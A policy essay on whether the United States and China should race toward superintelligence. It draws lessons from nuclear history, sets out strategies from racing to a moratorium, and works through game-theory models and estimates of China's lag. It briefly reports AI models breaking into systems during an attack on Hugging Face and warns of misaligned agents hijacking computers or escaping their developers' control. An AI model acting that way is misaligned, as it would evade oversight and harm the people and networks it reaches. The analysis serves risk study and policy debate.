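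In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the fear was baseless. Ellsberg recalls that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The official estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

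By then the United States had committed itself to a large missile force, and it had about 1,000 in place by 1967. Belfield estimates that the scare caused such missiles to be built around five years sooner. When an American official revealed in October 1961 that the gap didn't exist, Khrushchev was humiliated in front of a party congress. Belfield suggests that this added to the tensions that led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. It is hard to know how much, because the Soviets had other reasons to put missiles in Cuba, such as protecting a Communist ally from invasion.

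The missile gap was one of several serious mistakes about a rival's weapons.

| What people feared | What they expected | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Attacks as early as 1943 | Germany had a small research programme |
| Soviet atomic bomb | About a decade away in 1945 | First test in 1949 |
| Soviet long-range bombers | Hundreds by the late 1950s | About 30 of the feared M-4 in 1956, and 93 ever built |
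| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961 | 4 by Ellsberg's account, 10 to 25 launchers in the official estimate |
| Secret American germ weapons | A programme that continued after a ban in 1972 | President Nixon had ended it in 1969 |

The Soviet Union made the last of these mistakes. It assumed that the United States would cheat on the ban and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet atomic bomb is the only case in the table where people underestimated a rival.

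People can also benefit from exaggerating a threat. The Air Force made some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles and stood to receive many of the weapons meant to answer them. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to American technology companies, which know more about AI than most officials do and benefit when the government fears China. But people can also be sincerely wrong, as Ellsberg's pension shows, so a warning needs checking even when the person giving it has nothing to gain.

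Checking a rival's capabilities is partly easier with AI than it was with missiles. American analysts in 1958 couldn't borrow a Soviet missile, but CAISI and AISI can download China's open models and test them, which is why estimates of China's lag now differ by months and not by a factor of 50. It is harder to learn about unreleased models or a government's intentions. A photograph could settle the missile question because it could show missiles on their launch pads, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how good the model inside is or what it is for. Rendall and colleagues add that because AI is so hard to count, two countries might each think themselves stronger and go to war expecting to win.

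### Accidents and locks

Fear of a surprise missile attack made some accidents more likely. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock so that part of its force would be safe from such an attack, and some of the planes crashed. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs of nearly four megatons each. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. A safety engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

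The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. When nuclear-armed bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in bombs they carried went off and scattered plutonium. Strategic Air Command stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air soon after the Greenland crash, by which time it had enough missiles to do without the flights.

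Designers of nuclear weapons talk about a conflict between "always" and "never". A weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. Each safety device is another part that could fail when the order comes. Commanders who expect to have only minutes to respond therefore care more about "always".

Permissive action links, locks that open only with a code, were designed to stop a thief, a rogue officer or an ally from using a nuclear weapon. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 were shocked at how lightly American troops guarded the bombs on allied aircraft, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Strategic Air Command resisted them for its own weapons because a lost or late code could stop an attack. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later said that until 1977 the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros,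 which the Air Force denied. The Navy kept its submarine missiles free of such locks into the 1990s.

Protecting bombs against crashes and fires took even longer. Engineers developed a much better system of switches in the early 1970s, and the first weapons with it entered service in 1977. In 1990, almost 30 years after the North Carolina crash, a panel of physicists told Congress that only about half of the American stockpile had the new switches. Rivalry can't explain all of this delay. Refitting old weapons was expensive, and because no accident had caused a nuclear explosion, it was easy to believe the old designs were good enough.

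Armed forces thus put off precautions that could slow them down, even though they had no customers or shareholders to please. They now face the same pressure to limit human review of the targets an AI system selects. But a lock on a bomb works because the bomb is a physical object that its owner keeps. A company can put similar controls on a model that runs on its own servers, whereas anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train the safeguards out of it.

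An AI accident could also affect rivals directly, which a bomb accident usually wouldn't. If the bomb in North Carolina had exploded, it would have killed mostly Americans, and the main danger to the Soviet Union would have been that Washington might mistake the explosion for an attack. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would threaten every country, so each has a selfish reason to help the others with safety.

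The United States helped a rival make its nuclear weapons safer, on a small scale, when it told the Soviets about the idea of coded locks in the early 1960s. Research by Jeffrey Ding, as described by Hatz, suggests that explaining the idea may be enough for a simple device. More complicated safety technology requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side risks revealing secrets about its own weapons. Much of AI safety is probably closer to the complicated case, because examining a model works best with full access to it.

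### Selling reactors before they had been proved

Nuclear power resembles today's AI business more than nuclear weapons do, because private companies sold it to private customers. In December 1963 a New Jersey electricity company announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt reactor, Oyster Creek, from General Electric for a fixed price of about $66 million. At that price, the plant's electricity was supposed to be cheaper than electricity from coal. The largest nuclear plant then running in America produced under 300 megawatts, and no American nuclear plant had operated for more than about six years.

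General Electric and its main competitor, Westinghouse, sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices over the next few years. Each company wanted to establish itself before the other did, and both expected costs to fall as they built more. They were badly wrong about costs, and a RAND study in the 1970s estimated that they had lost as much as $1 billion on these contracts.

The low prices persuaded other electricity companies that nuclear power was commercially viable. They ordered about 50 more reactors in 1966 and 1967, mostly no longer at a fixed price, and some were designed to produce more than 1,000 megawatts. All these orders came before Oyster Creek, the first plant of the new generation, started producing electricity in 1969. American plants whose construction began between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, excluding interest.

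Larger reactors were also harder to protect. Engineers expected a thick building to contain the damage if the fuel melted in a small reactor, but in the mid-1960s they realised that the melted core of a large one might break through. Safety then depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. Nobody had tested these at full size, and when government researchers tried small models in Idaho around 1970, much of the water never reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible both for deciding whether the plants were safe and for promoting nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

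In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor that had entered commercial service three months earlier. Operators had not realized that a valve was stuck open, and they turned down the emergency cooling. Almost the same thing had happened 18 months before at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Ohio crew recovered in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to Pennsylvania.

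Competition between General Electric and Westinghouse was only partly to blame for this. The government also wanted nuclear power to succeed, and in 1957 it limited the industry's liability for an accident, which weakened the financial reasons for caution. The fixed-price contracts may even have made those first plants safer than some later ones, since the manufacturer had to pay for any faults it built in. Competition's clearest effect was to bring in many orders years before anyone knew how the new reactors would perform.

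AI companies learn about their products much faster than nuclear companies did. Within days of releasing a model, they see how millions of people use it, and they can change or withdraw it. An electricity company was stuck with its reactor for decades. But a reactor took years to build and needed a licence, which gave regulators time to demand changes, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines in an afternoon.

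Three Mile Island also changed how electricity companies treated each other. They saw that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a reason to pay for the others' safety. By the end of 1979 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of what went wrong. AI companies have a similar reason to work together, and after the attack on Hugging Face several of them found break-ins by their own models. But the electricity companies had local monopolies and weren't competing for customers, so they lost very little by sharing safety lessons.

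### Why the first plan for control failed

The United States proposed giving up its atomic monopoly less than a year after Hiroshima. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended that an international body own the world's uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the control system was working.

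The Soviets proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then agree on controls. Each side's plan required the other to take the bigger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and stop their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way of checking what the Soviets were doing. In December 1946 ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

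Hatz lists the reasons historians give for the failure, including the growing hostility between the two countries, their reluctance to give up sovereignty, American secrecy and politics in Washington. In a RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that no rival will consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to American proposals to limit frontier AI, particularly if they left it short of chips.

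Stalin might have refused any plan for international control. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and letting foreign inspectors travel around the Soviet Union would have been extraordinary for his government. Belfield wonders whether control would have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

Hatz also reviews a history of the plan by Zaidi and Dafoe, who are somewhat encouraged that governments discussed it at all. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered ideas that would normally have sounded naive, because the bomb had shocked them. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. A shock might create a similar opportunity, but the one in 1946 had largely passed before the two countries could agree.

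### What made later limits possible

The agreements that succeeded were much smaller. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm about radiation grew, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

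On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the others' borders. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the previous autumn, which helped them reach agreement. The ban ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, since testing continued underground. France and China refused to sign.

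Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos without asking permission. In 1955 the Soviets rejected Eisenhower's offer to let each country fly over the other, calling it spying. In August 1960 an American satellite returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy flights together. The Soviets soon had satellites of their own and stopped objecting to being photographed from space.

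The limits that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 depended on each country being able to count the other's launchers by satellite. The two countries restricted missile defences to two sites each and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which on land meant 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

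Satellites can't have been the only reason, because they had been taking photographs for 12 years by then. The military balance had also changed. In 1961 the United States was far ahead, so an agreement would have left the Soviets permanently inferior. By 1972 each country could destroy the other no matter what the other built, so another hundred missiles added little safety. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep everyone else from getting the bomb.

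Each agreement also shifted competition to whatever it didn't limit. The 1972 limits applied to launchers, but satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the number of launchers stayed frozen.

The closest thing in AI to a missile silo is a large data centre, which is hard to hide and full of chips that only a few companies can make. Several papers in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling chips the way governments control uranium. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and better software would make the permitted hardware more powerful without changing anything a satellite could see, much as extra warheads do for a missile. The political conditions are also less favourable, because neither the United States nor China yet believes that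 a further lead in AI would be worthless.

### Is electricity a better comparison?

Critics of the nuclear comparison, such as Scharre, object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has many. Hatz lists their other objections: private companies develop AI, it is hard to detect, people disagree about its risks, and it changes so quickly that an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency might always be out of date. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon might also keep it secret or restrict it when the public would gain more from wide use.

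Electricity, another possible precedent for AI, took decades to spread through American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share did not pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that the change was slow because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around the new motors. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding, who also studied the sharing of nuclear locks, argues that countries have gained most from technologies like this by spreading them widely, not by inventing them first. If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead in developing it would matter little.

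Electricity also became safer by ordinary means. Early wiring killed people and burned down buildings, so insurers paid for testing laboratories, and engineers agreed on a national code in 1897. Companies still competed fiercely, but under the same rules. Someone who expects AI to develop like this would focus more on standards, liability and inspection than on treaties.

The comparison with electricity works well for most of the AI that companies sell today, but it is weakest for the dangers that lead people to compare AI with nuclear history. Bad wiring could burn down a building or a neighbourhood, but it couldn't break into computer networks around the world or resist being switched off. Engineers learned from the fires, and nobody knows whether people would get the same chance after an accident with superintelligence.

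Hatz defends the nuclear comparison partly on the grounds that it can be useful without being close. People can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, as many critics of an atomic energy agency for AI have done. Nuclear history also supplies ideas that writers can adapt, such as deterrence, and shows that governments have at least considered drastic measures. However, all 43 works she reviewed already used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the people who wrote them were likely to find it useful. A similar review of works on electricity or aviation might support those comparisons just as strongly.

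Choosing a separate comparison for each question works better. Electricity is a better guide to how quickly AI will change an economy, and the reactor contest shows what can happen when companies sell a new technology faster than they learn about it. The missile gap is more useful for judging claims that a rival is about to pull ahead. None of these cases involved a technology that might act against its owners, so history is very little help in understanding the danger that would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

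## Is a country better off racing or holding back?

A government deciding whether to race to superintelligence must judge, without a close precedent, how likely the race is to end in disaster and how badly the loser would fare if it didn't. Racing makes sense if the danger is small and the winner will dominate the loser permanently, but winning is worth very little if a system built in a hurry would probably escape its makers' control. People who weigh these two risks differently have proposed four strategies.

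### Race to win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make many years of progress in one or two. He argued that a country well ahead when this began could soon have weapons its rival couldn't counter, perhaps not even with nuclear missiles. He thought the free world's survival would be at stake if that country were China. He also thought a lead was good for safety, because the leading country could give up some of it to get through the most dangerous stage carefully. Neither country would dare to do this if they were level.

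American officials usually make a shorter version of the argument. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, citing Reuters.

Whether a country is better off racing depends largely on whether first place would bring lasting dominance, and analysts disagree about that. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence with no gaps. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence designed them. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

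Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear could be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believes a rival is about to make its missiles useless has a reason to attack while they still work. So the stronger the case that the winner takes everything, the more reason the losing country has to stop the winner by force. The United States might also lose the race.

### Keep a lead and spend it on caution

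In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that democracies should stay ahead of China but wants them to use their lead to slow down. AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him. He warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

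His argument is strongest against people who treat the chance of disaster as fixed. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice. A model's risk depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can examine its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. All of these take time, which a country with a lead can spare.

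A country's lead in AI limits how far it can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead. He therefore wants that lead to be "as large as possible", and supports tighter chip controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic similarly wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research.

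One problem is that a year or two is longer than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average. Trying to widen the gap first may also provoke the race that the strategy is meant to avoid. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the state newspaper Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The newspaper is not neutral, but Beijing could easily read the plan that way. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to superintelligence to set a good example, it leads others to race too, and that it could set much the same example from second place.

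### Threaten to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy modelled on nuclear deterrence. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, by hacking the rival's networks to disrupt training or, in the worst case, by bombing its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and wanted governments to make it more stable, for instance by building large data centres away from cities.

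Deterrence is attractive because it requires very little trust. A country doesn't need to believe its rival's promises if it can respond to a broken one by wrecking the rival's AI project. The threat also gets stronger as the rival speeds up, which directly counters the incentive to race.

However, a country can only deter what it can detect. Since satellites can't show what a data centre is being used for, a government might attack an ordinary business or wait until it is too late. The two countries would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what would provoke an attack.

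Sabotage may not slow a rival for long, either. Around 2009 Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and later installed thousands more. An AI developer could recover faster, because centrifuges are slow to make but copies of a partly trained model can be kept in several places. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but it would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons, so the rival might not believe the threat. The threat of covert cyberattacks is more believable, but they do less damage. They could delay the rival by some months, though they would probably also make both projects more secretive.

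### Agree to stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

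The case for a halt is simplest if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. The first country to build one would then lose control of it, and the countries it beat would suffer just as much. A mutual halt would also remove the fear of a sudden shift in power, which might start a war. Countries could keep using the AI they already have, which businesses and hospitals have barely begun to adopt.

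According to an American Enterprise Institute commentary quoted by Roussel and colleagues, a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The commentary cites Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. But the Future of Life Institute didn't call for the United States to stop alone in its statement, so the objection holds only if China would keep racing after agreeing to stop. Whether China would want to keep racing depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

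### How the chance of disaster changes the answer

Suppose two countries each choose to race or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each is equally likely to get 10 or 2, which is 6 on average. A disaster leaves both with nothing, so the table multiplies each payoff from a race by the chance of avoiding one. It shows one country's expected payoff at three levels of danger. Each heading gives the chance of disaster with one racer, then with two.

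| What the two countries do | 10% and 20% | 50% and 60% | 50% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| This country races, the rival holds back | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| This country holds back, the rival races | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

If the risk of disaster is 10% when one country races and 20% when both do, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (9 to 6) or races (4.8 to 1.8), so both race and get 4.8 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. At 50% and 60% they are in an assurance game, in which a country does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same (6 to 5) and to race if it doesn't (2.4 to 1). At 50% and 90%, holding back is best whatever the rival does, because joining the race would almost guarantee a disaster.

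A country facing a careful rival is better off racing only if the chance of disaster from a lone racer is below 40%. If the rival is already racing, the choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. For example, if one racer creates a 50% chance of disaster, the other country is better off holding back if joining would raise that chance above about 83%. The RAND model excludes that possibility by assumption.

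The payoffs matter as much as the percentages. In the table, a disaster is worth 0, only slightly less than coming second, which is worth 2. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse might give it −100. With risks of only 10% and 20%, racing against a careful rival would then be worth −1, compared with 6 for holding back. If the rival races, racing would be worth −15.2 and holding back −8.2. So two officials can agree that the danger is 10% and still disagree about racing if one of them thinks Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad as extinction.

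### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues built a more detailed model to show that a moratorium could be in a country's own interest. Each of two countries either races or pauses, and the first to build superintelligence wins. A safe win is worth 1. The other quantities are:

- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely. At 0 the loser shares everything, and at 1 it gets nothing.
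- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the connection between being ahead and winning.
- The safety level, *s*, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues took this figure from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.
- A catastrophe costs both countries *C*, which can be much more than 1.

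Suppose the countries are level and the rival pauses. A country that also pauses wins half the time. If it races, it wins with a higher probability, *q*. It is indifferent between the two when

*W* × (*q* − 0.5)/*q* = (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*)

The fraction on the left is the share of a country's wins that are due to racing. The right-hand side is the risk from racing, a 15% chance of losing the value of the win and suffering the catastrophe. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%, and the two sides are equal when *C* is about 1.6. If *C* is higher than that, a country will pause as long as its rival does. A similar calculation shows how bad a catastrophe must be for a country to pause even if its rival races. The table applies these formulas to two evenly matched countries.

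| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because a country that races gains less for the risk it takes. When σ is 0.2, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning to only 68%. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing more attractive, because losing does less harm.

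Roussel and colleagues also find a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leading country pauses and the one behind races. For example, suppose *W* is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both countries do the same. If the other country paused, the leader would pause too, however small *C* was. If the leader paused, the other country would do the same only if *C* was above about 3.6, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is a problem for a plan to widen the American lead and then slow down, because a larger lead makes the United States readier to pause but can make China less willing to.

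The model's biggest weakness is that a country that "pauses" continues developing superintelligence in perfect safety and may still win. If a country really stopped while its rival raced, it would have no chance of winning, and the rival's AI would be just as dangerous as before. By the model's numbers, it would do better to race no matter how bad a catastrophe would be, so the last column of the table would disappear. A real halt could still last between countries that trusted each other, but under the model, a country has no reason to stop alone. The model is a better argument for slow, careful development than for the ban in the Future of Life Institute's statement.

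The uncertainty term in Roussel and colleagues' model, σ, measures how much luck decides who wins. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. Perfect safety is also a lot to expect of a pause, since even Amodei claims only that a pause of a year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Governments act on how dangerous they believe AI is, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the belief that it is dangerous is growing. They cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park the same year. But President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025, so official concern can also fall. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

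### Would China overtake a slower United States?

None of these models includes a follower whose progress depends on the leader, but China's AI companies partly depend on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that Americans should ask how far behind China would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and copying.

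In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China lags the US in AI by six to seven months, and that it would lag by 13 to 14 months if it couldn't follow American work. The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI's average. The second builds on an estimate by IFP, which started from the top American labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power. Based on how models have improved with more computing power, IFP calculated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

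ChinaTalk thinks the benefit of following is somewhat larger, because it also includes proven methods and cheaper training data. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of that benefit.

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States limits what its companies can use, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the country to lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing as the last. IFP estimates that a 16-fold computing advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, American labs that gave up half their computing power would eventually be just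 under ten months ahead, not counting China's gains from copying. If copying still saved China six and a half months, the real lead would be about three months, and giving up three-quarters of their computing power would erase it.

In the second scenario, American labs keep building at full speed but test each new model privately for longer before releasing it. If following American labs saves China about six months, and those labs hold models back for an extra six, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese models to stay about the same or even grow. American companies would lose some sales, but Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily get them.

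ChinaTalk acknowledges that the second scenario isn't really pacing, since abilities would keep growing inside the labs. More testing would protect the public from a faulty product but would do less to prevent accidents during development, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. The delay could also be hard to defend politically. If the best American models stayed private for an extra six months, the public ones would look barely better than China's to officials who already worry that the American lead is narrow.

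### How far can anyone trust the estimate?

The starting point of a seven-month American lead is fairly well supported. A joint American and British government assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in hacking, according to a speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models private for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

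Converting an advantage in computing power into a lead in months is much less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth about 14 to 29 months. An undated post from the AI Futures Project put America's computing power at five times China's but forecast that China would be only three to six months behind, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies.

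No one knows how much distillation helps, either. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That count doesn't show how many months the exchanges saved the companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of the three, attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in the model's design and denies that it came from distillation. ChinaTalk calls the available evidence scarce, and IFP relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1.

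American labs are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. But resellers still offer access through foreign accounts, and a Chinese lab can learn from the code a model writes without seeing its reasoning. Ideas also spread without access to the model. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

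China's supply of computing may soon shrink as well. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Rented computing makes up about a fifth of China's total and a third of the computing suitable for training the most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters, as VOA reported, that losing all of its foreign computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. But officials will decide on licences case by case, and ChinaTalk doubts that they will enforce the rule strictly.

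The seven-month estimate comes from a comparison with older American models, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how long the United States could wait without losing its lead. scaling01 contrasts that kind of measure with how long China will need to match today's best American model, which is the gap that a slowdown would use up. Catching up could take longer than seven months if Chinese labs had fewer new models to learn from. It could also take much less than 13 or 14 months, since they could keep learning from the models already on sale. Most safety testing takes far less time than that. On these figures, the United States could probably slow down for a few months and keep its lead, but stopping for Amodei's year or two without Chinese restraint would seriously risk losing it.

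Holding back would be riskier if AI had started to do most AI research. Coding is the skill where China seems to have gained most from American models and where it is closest to them, and a model that codes well enough can help build its successor. If China automated its research while the United States limited its own, an American lead measured at 2025's pace of progress would mean very little. That is a reason for the United States to pause early, while a month's pause still gives up only a month of its lead. But safety researchers may learn the most from the last and most capable models built before AI takes over most of the research, when a pause would lose the most ground.

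## Can rivals slow down together?

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 examine when competitors would keep to a joint slowdown and how much danger it could remove. Meanwhile, companies and governments were trying to arrange such a slowdown. By early December they had agreed on audits and talks, but none of their agreements limited speed.

### When both firms would rather wait

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold marks how capable AI can become before it outruns safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only when at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

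A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's AI improves. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace by keeping exactly to the threshold, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β). Racing therefore brings extra growth of

(1 − *g*)(α − β)

The risk of disaster counts against that extra growth. Danger can increase as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing risk into an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. Rivals do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when the effective hazard equals or exceeds the extra growth.

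Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and time is in years. Profits then grow at 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing. The difference is 0.05, so pacing is at least as profitable as racing if the hazard of a race is at least 0.05 a year, which is roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year.

Even then, each firm might race because it expects the other to. A firm that is ahead can remove the danger for a while by keeping to the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival is going to race whatever happens, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)α of its own growth by doing this, which is 0.15 a year in the example. There are therefore three possibilities:

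- If the hazard is below 0.05 a year, joint pacing can't last, because either firm would earn more by breaking away.
- Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing can each last, as in an assurance game.
- Above 0.15, pacing can last but a permanent race can't. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

Getting stuck in the outcome where both firms race can be expensive. With a hazard of 0.1 a year and a discount rate of 15%, a firm is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both pace and only 6.7 times if both race.

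Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth while they wait for it. If *g* were 0.8, pacing would be worthwhile at a hazard as low as 0.02 a year. Pacing is harder if firms start late. In the model, firms already far above the threshold keep racing, because they would otherwise have to pause for a long time and would be in danger throughout. That is a reason to arrange a slowdown before it seems urgent.

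The model assumes that both firms can see where the threshold is. A developer that wrongly thought it was still below the threshold would see no reason to wait. But the model counts only the firms' own lost profits, and a developer that also cared about harm to the public would be more willing to slow down.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

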